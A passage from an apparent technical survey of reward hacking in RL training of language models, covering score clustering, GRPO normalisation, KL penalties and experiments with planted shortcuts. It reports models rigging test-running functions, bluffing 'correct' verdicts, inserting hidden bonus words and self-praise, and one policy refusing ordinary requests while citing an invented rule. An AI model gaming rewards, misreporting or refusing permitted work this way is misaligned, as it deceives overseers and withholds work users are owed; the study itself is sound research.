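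A reward model that always ranks better answers above worse ones can still give equally good answers different scores. Suppose quality comes in whole-number grades, each grade adds s points to the score, and a surface effect adds or subtracts less than s/2. The surface effects of two answers then differ by less than s, so an answer one grade higher always scores higher. But two answers of the same grade almost never get exactly the same score, and the surface effect alone decides their order. Treating scores within εs of each other as tied helps only partly. If the surface effect is uniformly distributed, specificity (the share of equal pairs treated as tied) is ε(2 − ε), and discriminative ability for neighbouring grades (the share of pairs in which the better answer wins by more than the tolerance) is 1 − ε²/2. With ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%.

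All of this holds whether the shared grade is high or low. The paper's main example has six equally good answers, but the same algebra applies to eight equally bad ones, and its benchmark test treats all the wrong answers to a prompt as equal. If the score had only two levels, with the boundary halfway between bad and good, every answer in a uniformly poor pool would get the same score, and the answers' surface features would not affect training.

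In practice nobody knows where the boundaries are, so the method estimates them separately for each pool:

1. Score every answer, then score it four more times with a random 2% of the reward model's internal units switched off (a technique called dropout). The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the reward model is.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen margin, treating the errors as normal.
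3. Group the answers so that every pair in a group exceeds a chosen probability.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its group, from lowest to highest average score.

For Skywork V1, the margin was 10 points and the required probability was 0.8. Suppose each Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Djokovic and Hsieh Su-wei, a women's doubles champion with a score of −8.2, then have an 86% probability of being within the margin, so they can share a group. But Farah and his doubles partner, Juan Sebastián Cabal, would end up in a group with the two wrong names, so clustering removes some true distinctions as well as false ones.

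The same trade-off appears for four reward models on a benchmark of prompts that can have several correct answers. Each cell gives the figure for raw scores, then the figure for clustered scores. The last column is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct above all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% → 97% | 42% → 53% | 99% → 75% |
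| Skywork V2 | 98% → 96% | 45% → 50% | 88% → 68% |
| GRM | 97% → 83% | 41% → 79% | 83% → 35% |
| ArmoRM | 93% → 85% | 35% → 56% | 69% → 36% |

The last column matters for best-of-n because the system can return a wrong answer when it ties with a correct one, so clustering may lose a rare good candidate. If the answers in the top group really are equal, the system can pick one at random or return the shortest.

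The case for clustering is stronger in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, only one response followed the instructions. In the other 20%, both or neither did, and the preferred response used words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it hedged more. By step 112, its answer to a riddle contained "possibly" repeatedly. With clustered scores, the policy hedged less and kept its accuracy.

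The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B against the four existing reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. Clustering produced a clear improvement in 10 of 24 comparisons and no statistically clear decline in the other 14. Much of the benefit came from limiting the damage done by training. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, accuracy on a maths benchmark was 21% with raw scores and 45% with clustered ones, compared with 47% before training. The 14 comparisons without a clear decline include a fall from 52% to 33% with Skywork V2, where one of the three runs failed badly. All the runs used the same starting model.

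Clustering suits poor pools because the margin is a fixed number of points, so a pool whose scores all lie close together forms one group. But dropout measures a reward model's uncertainty and cannot detect a consistent bias. If a reward model reliably gives lists 15 extra points, a 10-point margin will still put lists and prose in separate groups.

### What the score may overrule

A large and stable score difference can still favour the wrong answer, so the designer also has to decide which decisions a high score can change. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) compared four selection rules on the same stored pools, each containing four answers from small policies. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Three of the rules returned, respectively, the first answer, the most common answer and the answer the judge rated highest.

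The fourth rule restricted the judge. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the default was the most common answer. The judge's choice could replace it only if that choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a separately derived answer that did. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the system returned a separately derived answer if it passed a check, and otherwise the most common one.

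| Rule | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300) | HotpotQA, new questions (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

The last column comes from 30 questions that Zhang and colleagues set aside until they had fixed the rule. The judge's favourite was right on three, the most common answer on six and the restricted rule on eight. The restricted rule kept the most common answer on 22 questions, took the judge's favourite on four and used a derived answer on four. It never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. With so few questions, its lead over the most common answer could easily be chance.

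Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to limiting what the judge can overrule, but the comparison does not isolate that effect, because the restricted rule also had access to an extra answer that was not in the pool. On GSM8K, the rule did not use the judge's preference, so the gain there comes from deriving and checking an answer. The HotpotQA results support a narrower point: letting a weak judge make the final choice gains almost nothing over a vote and may do harm. Using the evidence check in a training reward, along with six other measures, did not improve the policy.

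The restriction limits the judge's errors, because the judge can replace a correct common answer only when its own wrong choice appears in the documents and the correct one does not. But matching exact words rejects correct paraphrases and accepts any phrase that occurs in the documents, whether or not it answers the question. The rule also falls back on the most common answer when no answer has support. About 83% of the answers it returned on the 300 HotpotQA questions did not match the key, so a version that returned nothing when no answer had support might serve users better.

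Essays and jokes have no source documents to match against, and two samples are rarely similar enough to count as votes for the same answer. The designer can still limit the scorer's influence by keeping the first sample unless another answer outscores it by more than the clustering margin or beats it in a pairwise comparison in both orders. When all the candidates are similarly poor, this rule usually returns the first sample, with whatever surface features the policy normally produces.

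## How starting probabilities determine which shortcut training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a scorer's slight preferences can compound, whereas a selection rule affects one answer at a time. Which preference compounds first depends on how strongly a group's scores push the policy and how often the policy already produces each shortcut. The KL penalty affects how far the policy can change.

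### How dividing by the standard deviation hides a poor group

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model gives seven of them 2.0 and the eighth 2.4. The mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.132, so the eighth answer's group-relative advantage is 0.35 / 0.132 = 2.65. If the eighth answer had scored 9.0, the mean would be 2.875 and the standard deviation 2.315, so its advantage would still be 6.125 / 2.315 = 2.65. The other seven answers get −0.38 in both cases. The top answer therefore gets the same advantage whether it is slightly longer than the others or the only good one.

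The advantage of 2.65 is √7, the largest possible in a group of eight answers. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1). A group with one high score and the rest tied reaches that limit, however small the gap between the high score and the others. Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which gives 2.47 for both groups.

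With a pass/fail check, a group of answers that all pass or all fail has no effect on the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as s^G + (1 − s)^G, where s is the policy's success rate and G is the group size. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight are unanimous, and in nearly all of these every answer fails. On the same prompts, a continuous scorer nearly always produces a full-strength update.

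*PAPO* (2026) found that pass/fail rewards left about 40% of a 7-billion-parameter model's samples without a training signal early on and 69% later, as more groups of samples either all passed or all failed. Rewards that graded only the reasoning process kept the signal but led to reward hacking.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) isolated the effect of the division. Language-model agents worked on tasks in the simulator ALFWorld, earning 10 points for success and nothing for failure. They also received a bonus, totalling at most 0.1 per attempt, for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus accounted for most of the remaining difference in reward, and the division enlarged that difference. The agents ended up with perfect predictions but a success rate of about 1%, compared with 49.5% for agents trained without the bonus.

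Cutting the bonus to a tenth changed nothing, because the division cancels out its size. The largest advantages stayed at around 7, exceeding 2.65 because the software compared up to 200 individual steps rather than a handful of attempts. Removing only the division restored success to 51.6%. A random bonus with the same spread lowered success to 23.4% but did not cause a complete collapse, which supports the earlier distinction between random scoring errors and ones that a policy can exploit. Most of these figures come from single runs.

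### Training without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The top answers in the two example groups then have advantages of 0.35 and 6.125, so the doubtful winner gets about a seventeenth of the clear winner's weight.

The original objection to the division concerned pass/fail rewards, where it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The effect is milder there than with graded scores, whose gaps can be arbitrarily small. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one correct answer in eight has 66% of the influence of an evenly split group when the division is used, and 44% when it is not. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025)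 found that accuracy on competition maths was almost the same with the division (23.4%) as without it (23.5%).

Dropping the division can also keep a model from learning a behavior that the developer wants to reward. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time on average with ordinary GRPO, but 0% of the time without the division. Its tool-calling accuracy fell by only about one point.

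Dividing graded rewards does not always cause problems either. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommenders on the choices of up to 40 responders per example. With the division, matching one responder's choice could earn the same advantage as matching a choice that all 40 shared. One model's training diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its lists.

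Without the division, training still reinforces the answer that scored 2.4, because its advantage is still positive, but better groups in the same batch now outweigh it. This helps less when nearly every group is poor, partly because Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales updates according to their recent size. Wang also tried ignoring groups in which every attempt failed, which prevented the collapse but reached only 39.6% success. That method needs a pass/fail check, which essays and jokes don't have.

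### How often a shortcut appears

If the policy produces a shortcut with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in a group of G answers is

1 − (1 − p)^G

The table applies this formula to one group, to a step of 8 prompts with 8 answers each, and to 150 such steps. The judge-hacking experiments described earlier used these sizes. The calculation assumes that p stays constant.

| Starting probability | Group of 8 | Step of 64 | 150 steps (9,600 answers) |
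|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 62% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 1% |

A shortcut with a 1% starting probability appears about every other step, while one with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear during the run. The same limit applies to good answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct solution, because the model has no reward to learn from.

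Rarity slows learning even when training takes every answer into account. Shang and colleagues analysed training that uses the exact average update over all possible answers, and each answer's contribution to that update is still proportional to its probability.

### Why a shortcut rises slowly and then suddenly

A simple model gives every kind of answer its own adjustable weight and converts the weights into probabilities. The idealised growth law is

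rate of change of p = η × p × (shortcut's reward − average reward)

where η is the learning rate. Biologists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, to describe how a variant with above-average fitness spreads through a population. If the shortcut earns a bonus b and everything else earns nothing, the average reward is pb and the rate becomes ηb·p(1 − p). Growth is slow at first because p is small, fastest when p is 50%, and slow again near 100%.

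This law holds exactly for the natural gradient, which corrects for how weights translate into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent only resembles it. With an ordinary gradient, a rare shortcut's weight grows in proportion to its probability p, and a change in weight changes that probability in proportion to p as well. Early growth is therefore proportional to p², which makes the slow start much longer.

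*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding law for GRPO with pass/fail rewards. In the table below, the scorer rewards only the shortcut. Each row has its own unit of time, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Training rule | Growth proportional to | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | p(1 − p) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
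| GRPO with the division | [p(1 − p)]^1.5 | 43 | 14 | 11 |
| Ordinary gradient, no division | [p(1 − p)]² | 905 | 95 | 27 |

Under the last rule, the shortcut's probability stays below 10% for 97% of the time, and then the shortcut takes over quickly. Someone watching only the average score would see little change for most of the run. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the early phase, because a group with one rare, rewarded answer has a small spread, and dividing by it enlarges the group's signal. But the middle row assumes very large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a probability of 5%, a group of eight produces on average only 54% of the update the large-group formula predicts. Real takeover times, which the planted-shortcut experiments in the next section measure, also depend on batch size and learning rate.

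A common shortcut can delay the learning of a rarer one that earns more. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. When the mediocre answer started out more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrated on it and then stalled, because nearly every sample had an advantage close to zero. The delay grew as the best answer's starting probability fell, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily long.

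### Where a KL penalty would lead

The growth laws describe the route. The end point under a KL penalty has an exact formula, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to interpret this kind of training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

final probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

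where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model acts as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. A large β keeps the result close to the starting model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output, however rare it was.

Consider two shortcuts. Shortcut A has a starting probability of 0.01 and earns a bonus of 0.5. Shortcut B has a starting probability of 0.000001 and earns a bonus of 1. All other answers earn no bonus. The formula gives these final shares:

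| Penalty strength β | Other answers | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 89% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 0.07 | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.03 | Nearly 0% | 0.06% | 99.9% |

B overtakes A when its larger bonus outweighs its lower starting probability. A starts out 10,000 times as likely, so the optimum makes the two equally likely when exp(0.5 / β) = 10,000, which gives β = 0.5 / 9.21, or about 0.054. Below that value, the optimum makes B more likely.

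Training would probably never reach the policy given by the formula. In 100,000 samples from the starting model, A would appear about 1,000 times, while B would have about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Under the ordinary gradient, A's weight also grows about 5,000 times as fast as B's at the start (0.01 × 0.5 against 0.000001 × 1). With β at 0.05, the formula gives B more than twice A's share, but a run that never samples B will tend towards using A almost all the time.

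The shortcut that training finds (A) can therefore differ from the one that scores best (B). An auditor who searches for the highest-scoring text may find B and miss A. Sampling a few hundred answers from the starting model and scoring them would probably reveal A.

Training for longer has a similar effect to weakening the penalty. Under the natural gradient without a penalty, the policy at time t equals the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t (if η is 1). In the example, A reaches about half of all answers at t = 9.2, and B overtakes it only at t = 18.4. This may help explain why, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports from practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved the same distance from the starting model.

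The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation but usually applies the KL penalty separately, so the division leaves the penalty unchanged. If a group's standard deviation stays at 0.1, the division makes score differences ten times larger, and a β of 0.1 acts roughly like 0.01 on the original scores. The penalty is therefore relatively weakest on prompts whose answers score most alike, including many where every answer is poor.

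### When one prompt's update changes another

The analysis so far treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share one set of network weights. A shortcut with an average probability of 1% across prompts might appear in half the answers to one type of prompt and almost nowhere else. Training reinforces it quickly from the start on those prompts, and the updates may then make it more common on other prompts.

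Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured such spillover. In one of their tasks, a model judged whether a Python program was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward b, with no check. The verdict "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. The model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and still earn b. An honest "buggy" verdict earned more on average than the bluff when s × r was greater than b, where s was the share of the model's attempted counterexamples that worked.

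With s measured before training, that rule predicted the final outcome quite well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that satisfied it ended with the model nearly always bluffing. But the rule didn't predict that runs just above the threshold would move towards bluffing first, with honesty on the programming task falling nearly to zero before it recovered. This happened because half the programs were correct, and training on them reinforced the same verdict that was a bluff on the buggy ones. In the only run trained on buggy programs alone, honesty rose from the start.

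Spillover also occurred in the other direction. When s × r was three times b, two programming models reported bugs so readily that they accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. An auditor therefore has to check where the same words earn a legitimate reward, as well as measure how often a shortcut appears on prompts where it is wrong.

A model's success rate can also change during training. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov set the average reward for honesty slightly below the reward for bluffing. In all four runs with a working checker, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model's proofs improved quickly enough. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random with the same initial average, so better proofs did not increase the reward, and all four collapsed into bluffing.

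### Shortcuts built from common parts

Shortcut B's low probability also depends on the policy having to produce the whole shortcut at once. Many shortcuts have separable parts. The policy described earlier that refused ordinary requests also cited an invented rule and praised its own refusal. If a starting model produced each of three such parts independently in 1% of its answers, all three would appear together in one answer in a million, the same rate as shortcut B.

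If each part raises the score on its own, training can reinforce the parts separately before any answer contains all three. A group of eight answers contains any given part 7.7% of the time. Once every part appears in half of the answers, an eighth of the answers contain all three. The auditor should therefore estimate the probability of each part and score each part alone. A combination that raises the score only when complete remains as hard to find as its joint probability suggests.

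The theory of Shang and colleagues allows for this route, since reinforcing one answer also raises the weights of answers with similar features, but their experiments show that it can fail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb, and gave half the reward for each. The model tended to learn both when it already satisfied them about equally often. When it initially satisfied one much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only that one, and rewarding only responses that met both constraints could work better. In other cases, the model learned both quickly despite unequal starting rates. The starting probability of each part therefore helps predict whether training will combine them, but does not determine it.

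### Evidence that training stays near the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning is biased towards the solutions to a task that are closest to the starting model in KL divergence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers could reach similar accuracy on the new tasks, but it moved the model further from its starting point and made it forget more of its earlier skills.

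They then looked for the cause by comparing four training methods on the science questions. Two methods learned from the model's own current samples, and two from a fixed set of answers. In each pair, only one method penalised wrong answers. At the same accuracy, both methods that used current samples kept the model closer to its starting point than the methods that used fixed answers. The source of the training answers therefore seems to matter more than the penalties, which fits the account of discovery above.

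Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, but it isn't guaranteed to find the closest one. In a small image-recognition task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the nearest perfect solution directly, and supervised training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Their proof that training converges to the nearest solution assumes pass/fail rewards and a restricted class of policies.

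Rad and colleagues reach a different conclusion for their simplified version of GRPO. If two shortcuts earn the same reward and start at probabilities of 2% and 1%, the solution nearest to the starting model keeps them in a two-to-one ratio, at a KL distance of 3.5. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the likelier shortcut eventually takes over completely, at a distance of 3.9. A policy that always used a one-in-a-million shortcut would be at 13.8. The two theories differ on how much variety survives, but under both, training should settle on the common shortcuts.

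A shortcut can be harmful even if it keeps the policy close to the starting model. A policy that always uses shortcut A has stopped doing the task, yet its distance from the starting model is only 4.6. *RL's Razor* supports the two-shortcut example only indirectly, because its experiments rewarded success on real tasks and did not test competing shortcuts under a flawed scorer.

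## Experiments with planted shortcuts: frequency, task difficulty and overlap with success

A planted shortcut is a loophole that researchers deliberately add to the reward. Because they know what the loophole is, they can count how often a policy uses it and change one condition at a time to see what makes it spread faster. Two studies from 2026 did this with small language models. One varied how often the starting model used the shortcut and how hard the real task was. The other compared shortcuts that differed in how often they accompanied good answers.

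### A hidden bonus for one word

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to write short texts that met a list of requirements. A prompt about the benefits of exercise had nine, such as writing exactly five sentences, avoiding commas and using the word "energy" at least twice. A program checked them and gave a score, the visible reward. It also gave a hidden reward of 1 if the text contained a chosen word, usually "silver", and 0 if it did not. The prompt never mentioned this word. Training used a weighted sum, where w is the weight of the hidden reward:

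combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

To test the effect of frequency, the researchers dropped the requirements, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run. The words, chosen by trial and error, ranged from ones that suit such a story to ones that don't.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
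|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that were more common at the start spread sooner. Prime Intellect also says that above 1%, each doubling of the starting rate shortens the spread by three to five steps, and that below 1% the relationship flattens. The table gives little support for either claim. Only two words, "midnight" and "forgotten", started between 1% and 50%, which is too few to establish a trend. Below 1%, "copper" and "ocean" took almost equally long, but "Tuesday" took at least 55 steps longer than "copper", which was only twice as common at the start.

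The starting rates are also uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted words in 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words could be due to chance.

"Tuesday" took much longer to spread than exponential growth would predict. If it had grown exponentially at the same rate as "midnight" and "forgotten", it would have appeared in half of all stories by about step 28. The delay fits the slow start in the GRPO growth law better than it fits Prime Intellect's description, in which rare words follow the same exponential takeoff as common ones, only later.

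The delay may also be partly because "Tuesday" suits the task badly. As it spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The researchers think the model moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a named weekday fits more easily. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because copper keys and copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcut could therefore look for unexplained shifts in vocabulary, though some shortcuts, like "copper", would cause almost none.

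### Can a shortcut be too rare to learn?

Prime Intellect concludes that training will eventually amplify any shortcut with a nonzero probability, however rare. The experiment did not test this at very low rates. At its starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once in every five batches of 128, or about 20 times in a run, even if training never made it more common. A word with a starting probability of one in a million would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing in the run's 12,800 stories.

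Other experiments found shortcuts or targets that training failed to learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a 14-word film quotation exactly. Qwen2-7B, which started at about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Since 0.5% is roughly three times the measured starting rate of "Tuesday", the starting rate alone does not determine whether training succeeds. The models differ, and a single word can fit in many places in a story, while a quotation must be complete to earn any reward.

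In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent had to find a passcode made of three colours. When the starting policy found it 60% of the time, training raised the success rate to 100% within eight updates. With a different passcode, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero.

Whether a shortcut is rare enough to be safe therefore depends on the number of samples, because a longer run or larger batches can let training find it. The type of reward also matters. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviour they almost never produced at the start if the reward gave credit for partial progress, such as text that resembled the quotation. A shortcut earns partial credit in the same way if each of its parts raises the score.

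### When the real task is too hard or too easy

In the difficulty experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the researchers changed how the program calculated the visible reward.

| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the answers had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
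| Full credit for passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the visible task was out of reach, almost as fast when the policy had already solved it, and slowest when the policy could still improve. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients, the directions in which each reward pushes the model's weights. The training signal from each answer is mostly whether it scored above or below its group's average. The visible reward determines most of that signal when it differs between answers, but if every answer passes or every answer fails, only the hidden word makes their scores differ.

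The division in GRPO can produce this effect. Suppose w is 0.1 and one answer in a group of eight contains "silver". If all eight have the same visible reward, that answer gets the maximum advantage of 2.65. If the visible rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to the word, its average advantage is only about 0.9. Without the division, the word would add the same amount to an answer's advantage in both cases, so any competition would have to come from something else, such as an optimiser that rescales updates. Prime Intellect does not report which version of GRPO it used or the value of w.

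The same account may explain why a safeguard backfired. The researchers added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. They report that the policy took up the hidden word even more readily, though they give no step count. Many common words contain a "v", so the rule made the visible task harder and the visible reward stopped rising. That left the hidden reward as the main source of improvement.

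The rule was also a weak deterrent. If the program averaged it with the nine other checks, an answer that broke it lost a tenth of the visible reward, so adding "silver" still raised the total reward whenever w was above 1/11. An answer that contained "have" or "every" had already broken the rule, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty.

A system prompt telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired. "Silver" passed 50% at step 41 with this prompt, at step 51 with a prompt that allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, and at step 64 with no system prompt. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, "silver" again spread fastest under the prohibition, passing 50% at step 53 against step 66 without a prompt, but it did not take over within 100 steps under the permissive prompt. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made "silver"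 more likely despite the "not". They could have checked this by measuring how often the model used the word under each prompt before training, but they report no such rates.

All these comparisons rest on one reported figure per setting, with no repeat runs. The run without a system prompt appears to have the same set-up as the run that averaged all checks, yet "silver" reached half of all answers at step 64 in one and step 58 in the other, so a difference of a few steps may mean nothing. The two settings in which the policy could still improve differed by 19 steps, while the faster of them differed from the slower solved task by only seven. The evidence that moderately difficult tasks resist shortcuts is suggestive at best. "Silver" reached half of all answers in all five settings.

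The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells training services and the post announces free credits and prizes for people who run reward hacking experiments on its platform. However, outsiders can easily check the results, because the environment is public and one run cost $0.64 and took about 30 minutes.

A coding experiment with repeat runs supports the finding about tasks that are too hard. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn full reward by replacing the function that ran the tests. They ran each setting ten times, with the data in a different order each time. On a hard set, where the starting model solved 20% of the problems, every run ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, 60% of the runs did, and hacking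 began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems probably prevented hacking in some runs rather than just delaying it.

The mechanism is simpler because a correct program and a rigged test earned the same reward. In a group of 16 answers with one rigged test and no correct programs, the rigged answer's advantage is 3.87. If the group also has eight correct programs, the advantage falls to 0.88. These figures ignore a small extra reward for code that compiles. Wong and colleagues did not include a set of tasks that the model had already solved, so their results don't cover tasks that are too easy.

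Difficulty can also make a shortcut more common before training begins. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, all with loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. Most models, with no training on these games, exploited the loopholes more often as the games got harder. A hard prompt can thus increase both how often a policy samples shortcuts and the advantage each one receives.

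### Biases added to a judge

A keyword check is much simpler than a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that plants biases in a judge's score. It uses two copies of the same 27-billion-parameter model. One grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. The other only reports whether the answer has a particular feature. The reward is

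biased score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score is used as the measure of true quality. A judge model assigns it, so it can be wrong, but when two of the researchers graded a sample of answers themselves, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on medical questions (HealthBench) or on instructions with several constraints (VerInstruct). The researchers planted four features:

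- Lexical: particular words, such as forms of "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask".
- Tone: a warm or reassuring closing.
- Self-praise: a comment that the answer meets the request.
- Format: a fixed three-part structure.

They defined onset as the first step at which the biased score exceeded the rubric score by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers had the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result. The onset for format ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, but the other onsets varied by at most 46 steps.

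The study explains the different onsets mainly by how the feature relates to success, defined as a rubric score above 0.5. It measures this relationship with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column of the table compares each trained model with one trained without the bonus, using HealthBench for the medical runs and the instruction-following benchmark IFBench for the others.

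| Training set | Feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Change in benchmark score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | −9.6 |

Features that often appeared in successful answers tended to spread early. Wang and colleagues call this discoverability and argue that a policy takes longer to find a shortcut that rarely accompanies good answers, because it has to move away from those answers to find it. The shortcuts that spread last also did the most damage. Self-praise lowered the benchmark scores more than any other feature on both training sets, so early onset does not reliably indicate severity.

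The pattern is less secure than the table suggests. It comes from six runs, and both of the very low ratios come from the two self-praise runs. The researchers repeated the HealthBench lexical run and the VerInstruct format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87). If the pattern held, format would have spread first, but it spread much later, at step 316 against 133 with the smaller bonus and 262 against 70 with the larger one. The researchers nevertheless say the relationship holds at every bonus size.

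The odds ratio also has a weakness seen in the audit of judges. It pools answers from the first 60 steps, so it can reflect differences between prompts. For example, easy medical questions might invite both a warm closing and a good answer. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so an odds ratio calculated within prompts would be more relevant.

### After a policy has found the shortcut

Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability from exploitability, which is how fast a shortcut spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's share of answers rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format, whose share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The lexical shortcut on HealthBench, by comparison, went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps.

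Their explanation is that the format is hard for the policy to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time for lexical, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. That explains why format might never reach every answer, but it is a less convincing explanation for why format got stuck at 20% to 30%, well below what the model managed on request. The three-part structure may also have conflicted with the constraints in VerInstruct's prompts, though the study doesn't test this.

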